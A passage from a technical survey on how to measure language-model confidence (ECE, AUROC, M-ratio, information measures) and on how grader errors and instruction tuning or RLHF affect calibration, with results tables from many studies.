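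They then tried three ways to remove the effect. The first keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, a median of 78% of the questions. The second reweights the stronger model's answers. For example, to bring a model with 80% accuracy down to 60%, it gives each right answer a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. This assumes that a strong model's errors resemble the extra errors it would make if it were weaker, which is doubtful, because its few errors probably come from unusually hard questions. In the third, both models rate the same pool of answers.

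With three kinds of confidence, this made 120 comparisons. The model with the lower raw ECE kept its lead under all three procedures in only 28% of them. That figure makes raw ECE look worse than it is, because in another 21% only the shared pool changed the winner, and rating answers that include another model's is a different task from rating one's own. But at least one of the two accuracy corrections reversed the raw ranking in about half of the comparisons. Reversals were much rarer when the two models' accuracies were within ten percentage points of each other. Tuning often changes accuracy by more than that, so a difference in ECE between a base model and its tuned version may be weak evidence about their confidence.

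AUROC does not have this weakness. In the example with 98% and 92%, it is 1 at both levels of accuracy, because it depends only on how confidence is distributed among the right answers and among the wrong ones. But these distributions usually change when a model gets better at the task.

### Why AUROC rises with ability

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, makes the connection precise. It describes an observer who must say which of two kinds of stimulus is present, as a model does when it sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The theory sums up everything the observer can tell about a review in one number, the evidence $x$. For negative reviews, $x$ follows a bell curve centred on $-d'/2$, and for positive reviews one centred on $+d'/2$, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres, $d'$ ("d prime"), measures how well the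 observer can tell the two kinds apart. The observer answers "positive" when $x$ is above a criterion, which is zero if the observer favours neither answer.

One can estimate $d'$ from the answers alone. If $H$ is the share of positive reviews that the observer calls positive, $F$ the share of negative reviews that it calls positive, and $z$ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, then

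$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

With $H$ at 84% and $F$ at 16%, for example, $d'$ is $1 - (-1) = 2$.

Evidence far from zero is more reliable than evidence close to it. When both kinds of review are equally common, the best possible confidence follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{right} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d'|x|}}$$

Two unbiased observers can both report exactly this probability and still have different AUROCs. An observer with a $d'$ of 1 is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of about 0.66, while one with a $d'$ of 2 is right 84% of the time and has an AUROC of about 0.80. Both are perfectly calibrated and make full use of their evidence. But when the evidence is weak, many right answers are lucky guesses made when $x$ was close to zero, and no confidence based on $x$ can distinguish these from wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.66 can therefore mean that a model assesses its own answers poorly,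 or that it assesses them as well as its evidence allows.

Psychologists ran into this problem with human subjects, and Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, review the measures that signal detection theory offers. The most widely used is meta-d'. As Rahnev (2025) recounts in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Maniscalco and Lau introduced it to express the quality of confidence in the same units as $d'$. One takes the distribution of confidence ratings on right answers and on wrong answers, and searches for the $d'$ at which an ideal observer would most probably have produced them. The fit keeps the observer's preference for one answer over the other at its measured level. Dividing the result by the actual $d'$ gives the M-ratio:

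$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

Both ideal observers have an M-ratio of 1. An observer with a $d'$ of 2 would have an M-ratio of 0.5 if its ratings separated right from wrong answers only as well as those of the ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1. The ratio can exceed 1 when the observer gains further evidence between answering and rating.

### Three assistants on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean applied this method to three released assistants: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three separate tasks, the models judged whether a sentence or phrase was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. Each sentence went into a new conversation, and the model returned an answer and a confidence from 1 to 5. The sentiment task, where the models made few errors, used 20,000 sentences, and the other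 two used 10,000 each.

| Model and task | d' | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sentiment | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek, sentiment | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek, speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek, missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral, sentiment | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
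| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral, missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every M-ratio was reliably below 1, so all three models left some of their evidence unused, though not most of it. DeepSeek's results best show why the correction matters. By AUROC alone, its confidence looks useful on sentiment and nearly worthless on missing words. But its M-ratio is almost the same on both tasks, which suggests that it had much weaker evidence on missing words and used a similar share of it. Across the nine conditions, AUROC and $d'$ had a rank correlation of 0.9.

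The two scores can rank a pair of conditions in opposite orders. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77), and both differences are statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean chose this pair as an illustration, and its two conditions differ in both model and task. When they compared different models on the same task, AUROC and M-ratio mostly led to the same conclusions.

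Ability is probably not the only reason for the low AUROCs. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5 had a meta-d' of 2.0. An ideal observer with that meta-d' would have an AUROC of about 0.80, but GPT-5's was 0.73. The rating scale is a likely cause. The models used all five points only on the sentiment task, and tied ratings between right and wrong answers lower the AUROC. Meta-d' is less sensitive to ties because it fits the thresholds between ratings, but it assumes that the evidence is normally distributed.

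*Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had earlier introduced a very similar ratio, called DMC. The researchers took eight multiple-choice test sets, on subjects from mathematics to business ethics, and made two-option questions by pairing the right option with each wrong one. GPT-3.5's ratio was about 0.32 when the model simply stated its confidence and 0.60 when confidence was measured by agreement among its sampled answers. The corresponding ratios were 0.36 and 0.72 for GPT-4, and 0.25 and 0.38 for LLaMA2-70B. The method of obtaining confidence therefore mattered at least as much as the model. The subject seemed to make almost no difference, which the researchers took as evidence that they had separated self-assessment from ability.

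That last result is suspiciously stable. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation of the ratio across the eight test sets was less than 1% of its mean, whereas Servajean and Servajean's 95% intervals reached 0.05 to 0.12 on either side even with 10,000 answers per estimate. A measure can also be stable because it misses real differences. The comparison with AUROC is questionable too. For plain verbal confidence, Wang, Wu and colleagues report a standard deviation of AUROC equal to 73% of its mean, but that figure could not exceed about 38% if all eight AUROCs lay between 0.5 and 1. Either GPT-3.5's confidence was higher on wrong answers than on right ones in several subjects, or there was an error in the calculation.

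### Where the M-ratio stops working

The M-ratio removes much of the influence of ability, but not all of it. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, used simulations and human data to show that it still depends somewhat on how well people do the task. It also had poor test-retest reliability at the usual numbers of trials, so the same person could score quite differently if tested again. Rahnev tested 17 measures on six large sets of human judgements. All of them fell when Rahnev corrupted some confidence ratings, as a valid measure should, but many depended strongly on task performance and none had every desirable property. According to Servajean and Servajean, Rahnev still considers the M-ratio a good default. Poor reliability is a smaller problem for language models, since researchers can test a model on 10,000 questions.

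Open-ended questions are a bigger obstacle because meta-d' needs a choice between two alternatives, and "Who was the third president?" offers none. One workaround is to relabel the answers as "correct" and "incorrect" and treat these as the two stimuli. Cacioli (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that this defeats the purpose. Both $d'$ and meta-d' are then computed from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio, the M-ratio, stays close to 1 however good or bad the confidence is. In Cacioli's data, the remaining differences in M-ratio almost perfectly followed the relative spread of confidence on wrong and right answers. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that relabelling may violate the method's assumptions. Pairing options, as Wang, Wu and colleagues did, avoids the problem but replaces the original question with an easier one.

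Cacioli turns instead to a measure from information theory:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The measure takes the average reduction in uncertainty about whether an answer is right once one sees the confidence, and divides it by the uncertainty beforehand. Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 1. The measure works for any kind of question, but unlike the M-ratio, it adjusts only for the share of right answers and not for the quality of the evidence behind them. The two ideal observers with a $d'$ of 1 and 2 therefore score about 0.06 and 0.19, although both use all their evidence.

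Cacioli tested the new measure on one base model, Llama-3-8B, and three instruction-tuned models of similar size, including the tuned version of Llama-3-8B. The models answered 8,000 trivia and factual questions at seven sampling temperatures, and their confidence was the average log-probability per token. On the trivia questions at a temperature of 1, the base model's confidence was the most informative, scoring 0.30, compared with 0.26 for its tuned version and 0.15 for Gemma-2. On both question sets, the new measure ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC.

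### When the grader makes mistakes

Another difficulty with open-ended answers is deciding which are correct. With thousands of answers, researchers usually leave this to a program. The first two versions of Cacioli's study reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, in a perfect inverse ranking. Mistral-7B seemed to be both the least accurate model and the best at recognising its errors.

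The cause was the grader, which compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and often marked a correct answer wrong when it appeared inside a longer sentence. A check against 1,200 human judgements showed that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With a better grader, Mistral's accuracy on trivia rose from 43% to 56% and its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79. Mistral also dropped from first place to third on the information measure. The inverse ranking weakened on the trivia questions and disappeared on the other set, and Cacioli withdrew the claim. Even with the better grader, 18% of the rejected answers were correct in a further check on seven models.

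Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove when such mistakes are harmless to a comparison. Let $t$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $u$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Suppose that, among truly right answers and among truly wrong ones, the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with confidence. Comparing an answer marked right with one marked wrong then gives the true AUROC with probability $tu$, its mirror image with probability $(1-t)(1-u)$, and a coin toss otherwise. Their formula simplifies to

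$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (t + u - 1)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

When $t$ and $u$ are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and a true AUROC of 0.70 as 0.66. Both scores move towards 0.5, but the better method still scores higher as long as $t + u$ is above 1, so with enough data we can recover the correct ranking.

The result changes when the grader's mistakes and the model's confidence have a common cause. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, half are short and half are long, and each half has 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The confidence depends only on length and is higher for short answers, so it carries no information about correctness, and its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects 20 of the 35 right answers that are long, it marks 50 answers right, 35 of them short, and 50 wrong, 35 of them long. The measured AUROC is then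 0.70, and grading more answers the same way would not bring it closer to 0.5.

Common measures of confidence and correctness can both give longer answers lower scores. One common measure of confidence is the product of an answer's token probabilities, which shrinks with each additional token. A common grader, ROUGE-L, measures word overlap with a reference answer, and many studies count a score of 0.5 or more as correct. If the reference is "Thomas Jefferson", the answer "The third president of the United States was Thomas Jefferson" scores only 0.33 because it contains eight other words, while the wrong answer "Thomas Edison" scores 0.5.

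Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods on four instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, and changed only the grader. Of the seven graders, some used word overlap, some used numerical representations of meaning, and some used another language model as judge. The ranking of the confidence methods changed with the grader. The researchers included answer length as if it were a confidence method. It competed well with the real methods under the graders based on overlap and representations, but came last when language models judged the answers.

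Santilli and colleagues had four people check each of 450 answers to find out which graders to trust. The language-model judges agreed most with the human verdicts and showed the least bias from length. But all 450 answers came from one model, and a judge can have other biases. If the same language model supplies the confidence and grades the answers, it may assign high confidence to its mistakes and also mark them as correct. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge against people before using it on a new task. Probes need the same care, since their training labels also come from a grader. A probe trained on word-overlap labels can learn to predict which answers are short, and a test that uses the same grader would give it a better score for doing so.

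### Matching the score to the question

A model's user does not necessarily need to separate confidence from ability. In Cacioli's study, Gemma-2 had the least informative confidence of the four models, but keeping only the more confident half of its trivia answers raised its accuracy from 63% to 80%. The base Llama's accuracy rose much more, from 48% to 74%, but was still lower than Gemma-2's. A user who can discard half of the answers should therefore prefer Gemma-2. The difference in gains should matter more to a researcher who wants to know whether tuning damages confidence.

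| Question | Suitable score | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Are answers given with 70% confidence right 70% of the time? | ECE | Several choices of bins, and similar accuracy if one compares models |
| How good are the probabilities overall? | Brier score | The model's accuracy alongside it |
| Does confidence rank right answers above wrong ones? | AUROC | A grader whose mistakes are unrelated to confidence |
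| How much of its evidence does the model use in its confidence? | M-ratio | A choice between two options, and thousands of answers |
| How accurate are the answers that remain after discarding the least confident? | Accuracy on the share kept | The accuracy before discarding any |

None of these scores shows where a model's confidence comes from. A model can have an M-ratio of 1 even if its confidence is based on clues in the question that an outside observer could use just as well.

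## Models compared before and after tuning

Developers of open models often publish both a base model and the assistant they made from it, so researchers can ask both the same questions and see how confidence changed. Most of these comparisons measure calibration, and they largely show that tuning makes it worse. The few that measure discrimination have mixed results.

### Early results

OpenAI drew attention to the loss of calibration after tuning in its 2023 GPT-4 report, which included one calibration plot for the base model and one for the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise the finding as showing that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. OpenAI did not publish the base model, so outsiders could not easily repeat the test. A calibration plot compares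 confidence with accuracy in each bin. Unless it also gives the number of answers in each bin, readers cannot tell how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had found the same problem and the same fix. Their paper is mostly about base models, but they ran a quick experiment on an assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. It looked badly calibrated until they applied a temperature of 2.5, and this one value worked fairly well on several different tests. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no temperature could correct.

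Later work suggests that one temperature is often not enough to calibrate a tuned model. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small added component that predicts a separate temperature for each token. On three tests of RLHF models, it improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods. This is consistent with the idea that tuning sharpens some probabilities more than others.

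In the other well-known early study, *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia questions, science exam questions and TruthfulQA. The models' verbal confidence was usually better calibrated than their probabilities. On the trivia questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.140 with its probabilities, 0.068 with a stated percentage, and 0.050 when the prompt asked for two guesses with a probability for each.

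Most of these companies did not provide token probabilities, although people often cite this result as an improvement over token probabilities. Tian and colleagues instead measured the agreement among ten sampled answers to each question. Temperature scaling reduced ChatGPT's ECE on trivia only from 0.140 to 0.097, perhaps partly because the estimated probability is exactly 1 when all ten samples agree, and no temperature changes it.

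Verbal confidence was also not generally better than sampled probabilities for sorting answers. The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, starting with the most confident answers. Unlike the AUROC, it also rises when a model gets more answers right. On trivia, stated percentages scored slightly higher than sampled probabilities for ChatGPT (0.879 against 0.869), but clearly lower for Claude 1 (0.839 against 0.915) and Llama-2-70B-Chat (0.793 against 0.865).

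The calibration advantage of verbal confidence may not extend to small open models. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested three tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice tests. Verbal confidence had a higher ECE than the answer probabilities in eight of the nine combinations of model and test, and an equal ECE in the ninth. Tian and colleagues also found the benefit much less consistent for Llama-2 than for the commercial models.

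### Six pairs on one test

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked how much of the damage comes from tuning itself and how much from the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant messages. Earlier studies had tested tuned models only with the template and base models only without it, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues added a third condition, giving the tuned model the same plain prompt as the base model. They used MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects, and measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters.

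| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
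| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. The accuracy gain cannot explain the rise in ECE, because higher accuracy alone would have lowered an overconfident model's ECE.

Individual models differed widely around these averages. Llama 3.1 70B had about the same ECE after tuning (0.109) as Gemma 3 27B had before it (0.103). The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B with the template, which got 41.9% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.421 and a Brier score of 0.416. A model with that error rate that gave 100% confidence to every answer would score 0.419 on both measures, so Gemma 3 4B must have come very close to doing that.

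The test probably had only 285 questions, or five per subject, since fifteen of the eighteen accuracies in the paper are multiples of 1/285 to the last printed digit. That is enough to establish a jump like Gemma's, but not to conclude much from a difference of one or two points between two models.

### Confidence in one's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models for their confidence explicitly, using P(True), a percentage and the seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They proposed each of the four options in turn as the answer, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong. Even without the template, the tuned model had a higher ECE than its base version in all 18 combinations of model and method.

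Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues next varied who appeared to have given the answer. They put it either in the assistant's message, as if the model had already given it, or in the user's message. The models were more confident in the answer when it appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. The researchers call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect.

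The researchers supplied these "own" answers by writing each option into the assistant's message, including options the model would never have chosen. The effect therefore comes from the answer's position in the conversation, and is not evidence that a model recognises its own work. For percentages and phrases, the wording also changed from "the answer" to "your answer", which may account for part of the difference.

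The size of the effect varied greatly. With phrases, it was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and under 3 for Llama 3.1 70B. It also appeared on grade-school mathematics, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options, where the averages ranged from 8 to 20 points. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, it was 8 to 22 points, depending on the method.

A simple possible fix for ownership bias is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model about it. The table gives the average ECE across the six models.

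| Method | Base model | Tuned, answer shown as its own | Tuned, answer shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrases | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The repair undoes about half of the damage to P(True) and most of the damage to percentages. With phrases, the tuned models end up better calibrated than the base models. But this does not mean that they have become better at recognising errors, because lowering every confidence by the same amount would also have reduced the ECE. The models were far too confident in all the options. Only one of the four is correct, so their confidences should add up to 100%, but when the answers appeared to be the model's own, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. When the answers were attributed to the user, it was between 135% and 243%.

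The Brier scores are consistent with this. Giving 25% to every option earns a score of 0.1875 but doesn't help in choosing between them. After the repair, the average Brier score was 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only the phrases did better than the constant 25%, and only slightly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the change of speaker improves the ranking at all.

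### Other languages and other measures

Most tuning data is in English or a few other widely used languages, but the overconfidence also appears in other languages. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, compared models on translations of MMLU into 42 languages and on a harder version with up to ten options in 29 languages. They used released models as well as three base models that they tuned themselves on public instruction datasets. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

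On the 42-language test, how much tuning worsened calibration depended on both the model and the data. Gemma2-2B's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.317 with one dataset and to 0.185 with another. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0.023 to about 0.07 with either. Mistral-7B was an exception on the harder test, where its ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13, possibly because its accuracy rose.

Huang, Lu and colleagues reduced the damage with label smoothing. Ordinary training on example responses gives the next token in the text a target probability of 1 and every other token a target of 0. Label smoothing mixes this target with equal probabilities for all $K$ possible tokens, so that the target for token $k$ becomes

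$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[k = y] + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

where $y$ is the actual next token and $\beta$ here sets the amount of smoothing. With $\beta$ at 0.1, ECE on the 42-language test was between 0.032 and 0.046 for all three models and both datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. Smoothing English data thus helped in other languages too. But it works by discouraging high probabilities everywhere, and the researchers measured only calibration error, so the result does not show that the models got better at telling their errors apart.

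*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* also compares models with people, using 15 pairs of base and tuned models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers measured human uncertainty on each question by how widely people's answers were spread over the options, or by how long people took to answer. Base models tended to be uncertain about the same questions as people, though the correlation was weak to moderate. Tuning weakened this correlation. It also worsened calibration on multiple-choice questions by many of the measures, but improved it on open questions by some.

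Tuning makes a model's uncertainty agree less with people's. This matters because some of a base model's useful confidence may reflect how hard a question is for everyone, and tuning seems to weaken even this signal. However, the questions that divide people are not always the ones a model gets wrong, so agreement with human uncertainty cannot replace AUROC.

Proskurina and colleagues found that the effect of tuning depends on the kind of confidence. In their three pairs of models, the ECE of the answer probabilities rose in all nine cases, while the ECE of verbal confidence fell in six. Such a fall can reflect little more than a change in average confidence. On a test of grade-school science, Llama-3.1-8B was right 82.2% of the time both before and after tuning, but its average verbal confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, and the ECE of that confidence fell from 33.0 to 8.5 points. The base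 model's confidence was 33 points too low on average and the tuned model's about 8 points too high, so the shift in the average accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

They mainly wanted to know whether reasoning becomes less varied as confidence rises. They sampled five explanations for each question and measured how much the wording overlapped. After tuning, the explanations resembled each other more in all nine cases. On one test, they checked this with explanations of equal length, using only questions where both versions chose the same answer, and the result held. Changes in diversity did not consistently accompany changes in calibration. But if a tuned model's samples resemble each other more, their agreement may be weaker evidence that the answer is right.

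Verbal confidence and token probabilities can also differ. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the averages of the two across many combinations of model, task and prompt. Their correlation was 0.26 for base models and practically zero for tuned ones. Both kinds of confidence were often close to their maximum in tuned models, which leaves little variation to correlate. Tuning may also weaken the correlation by changing how models express their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. It identified a direction in the base models' activations that controls verbal confidence, and the same direction still raised or lowered verbal confidence in the tuned versions.

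The choice of measure can determine whether tuning appears to harm calibration. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, varied the models, tasks, calibration metrics and ways of extracting confidence. Tuning did not always seem to harm calibration at first, but it consistently did under stricter conditions of analysis.

### Whether confidence still ranks the answers

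Two studies from autumn 2026 report AUROC before and after tuning. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) compared two pairs of programming models on 378 short tasks. A program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, and confidence was measured as the average probability of the program's tokens.

| Model | AUROC, base | AUROC, tuned | 95% interval for the change |
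|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder | 0.523 | 0.509 | −0.091 to 0.065 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.439 | 0.565 | 0.045 to 0.209 |

Both models became more confident in failing programs after tuning. OpenCoder's average confidence in them rose from 0.87 to 0.92, but its confidence in correct programs rose by a similar amount, and its ability to rank correct programs above failing ones stayed close to chance. DeepSeek-Coder was more confident in failing programs than in correct ones before tuning, and slightly more confident in correct ones afterwards. Tuning can thus make a model more confident in its errors but also better at distinguishing them from correct programs. Average token confidence is a crude measure, however, because most tokens in a program are routine and one wrong comparison sign barely changes the average.

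The second study, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports a much worse outcome. The researchers asked five pairs of base and tuned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 22,267 factual questions. They counted the wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence, measured as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The base models gave 38 to 104 such answers, and the tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each of these questions, the tuned models kept repeating the same false answer in 68% of cases.

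Tuning also moved many right answers above 95% confidence, so these counts do not show that confidence became less informative. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of right answers above this threshold rose from 11% to 49%, and the share of wrong answers from 0.4% to 4.9%. After tuning, a right answer was still ten times as likely as a wrong one to be above the threshold. Much of the increase in confident errors therefore comes from a general rise in confidence. A user who keeps the old threshold is still worse off, because the share of errors among answers above 95% rose from 3 or 4% in the base models to between 11 and 26% in the tuned ones.

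Huang, Li and colleagues also measured semantic entropy, which is low when a model's repeated answers mean the same thing and high when they differ. Its AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones. If the second figure held for factual questions in general, tuning would have made agreement among samples useless for finding errors. But they describe repeated sampling only for the confident errors, so the AUROC may come from a set of unusually confident answers, where a low score is expected.

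The paper's figures are also inconsistent. In one table, tuning lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52% to 42%, but the counts in another imply a rise from 36% to 48% on the same questions. In both tables, though, the tuned models' right answers were at least four times as likely as their wrong ones to have a confidence above 95%. Token probabilities were therefore still quite informative about errors after tuning, regardless of how semantic entropy changed.

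Two other studies point to a smaller loss. In Cacioli's comparison, described earlier, the base Llama-3-8B's confidence was only slightly more informative on trivia questions than its tuned version's. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened both the ECE and the selective-accuracy score of Llama-2-70B's probabilities. The evidence that tuning harms discrimination is much weaker than the evidence that it harms calibration, and DeepSeek-Coder's improvement shows that the harm is not inevitable.

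### What released pairs cannot show

A released pair includes the model before and after tuning, but not the versions in between. The tuned model may have gone through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, each with its own data. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' conclusion that post-training is the main source of miscalibration therefore applies to this whole sequence. The large difference between Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 4B could come from the training method, the data, model size or the amount of training.

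Even the relative effects of tuning and the template are uncertain. On MMLU, ECE rose by 15.8 points, of which the template accounted for only 2.7. Huang, Li and colleagues made a similar comparison on their factual questions and also concluded that the changed parameters matter most. But for Llama-3-8B, they counted 18 confident errors from the base model, 108 from the tuned model without the template and 637 with it, so most of the increase appeared only with the template. The same was true of Qwen3-8B, while for Mistral-7B the two effects were about equal. The base models' prompt also included two solved examples, which the tuned models' plain prompt lacked.

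Other studies provide evidence about the individual tuning steps. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and the human feedback data, and identified RLHF as a key cause of overconfident wording. Huang, Lu and colleagues showed in their tuning runs that training on example responses can damage calibration even without preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one Mistral lineage and found that the base model and the version tuned only on example responses were both better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

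## Experiments that vary the tuning method

Researchers can find out which part of tuning affects confidence by training copies of one model in different ways. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) did this in *Know When You're Wrong* with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small assistant model. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning (log loss on example answers), one with GRPO and a reward for correctness, and one with DPO. All three trained for 1,600 steps on the same data from seven tasks.

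For the four tasks with a fixed list of answers, the researchers used the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. The other three tasks are arithmetic word problems, trivia questions with retrieved documents, and trivia questions without them. For these, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes", a form of P(True), as its confidence.

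| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but ECE fell with both methods, and AUROC barely changed with GRPO. Because the starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, the experiment cannot show how reinforcement learning affects a well-calibrated model. Further reinforcement learning left most of the overconfidence in place, while supervised training removed most of it.

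The supervised result also doesn't carry over to ordinary instruction tuning. The training data included self-evaluation examples, in which the model had to say whether an answer was correct. For arithmetic and trivia, training with log loss therefore directly fitted the probability later used as the model's confidence. For the other four tasks, the model trained on labelled questions from the same datasets as the test.

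The changes in AUROC differed by task. DPO's drop came almost entirely from arithmetic, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks barely changed, from 0.812 to 0.811. GRPO raised average AUROC from 0.822 to 0.851 on the three tasks that used self-evaluation and lowered it from 0.795 to 0.778 on the other four.

Results for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, show that a model can be badly overconfident and still rank its answers well. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. After GRPO, average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the groups, yet accuracy rose from 72% in the lowest of the nine to 99% in the highest. Differences in confidence too small for a user to notice still tracked accuracy. After supervised training, average confidence ran from 0.61 in the lowest group to 0.99 in the highest, and accuracy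 from 58% to 99%.

In practice, this mainly gives more control over how often the model looks up documents. The researchers let the model do so for trivia questions on which its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a look-up only from 25% to 31% for the original model, but from 2% to 84% for the supervised one. When the models looked up documents for about a fifth of the questions, however, their accuracy rose by similar amounts, 7.9 and 8.3 percentage points.

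Supervised training can reduce a model's accuracy. Training on the arithmetic dataset's worked solutions cut accuracy on that dataset from 92.5% to 83.1%. When the researchers instead sampled solutions from the model itself and trained it on the correct ones, accuracy rose to 94.6%. Accuracy on trivia questions without documents still fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%.

### Reward models that prefer confident wording

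In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the reward models used for RLHF cause overconfidence. They took responses from a standard test of reward models and made two copies of each, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10) added and one with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when the test labeled the response as the worse of a pair. The copies were otherwise identical, so response quality cannot explain the difference in ratings.

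Leng and colleagues used PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, to test whether this bias reaches the tuned model. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B's verbal confidence on commonsense questions that it answered without reasoning first.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| PPO with ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
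| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| The same prompts, retrained reward model (PPO-M) | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| The same prompts, adjusted reward (PPO-C) | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

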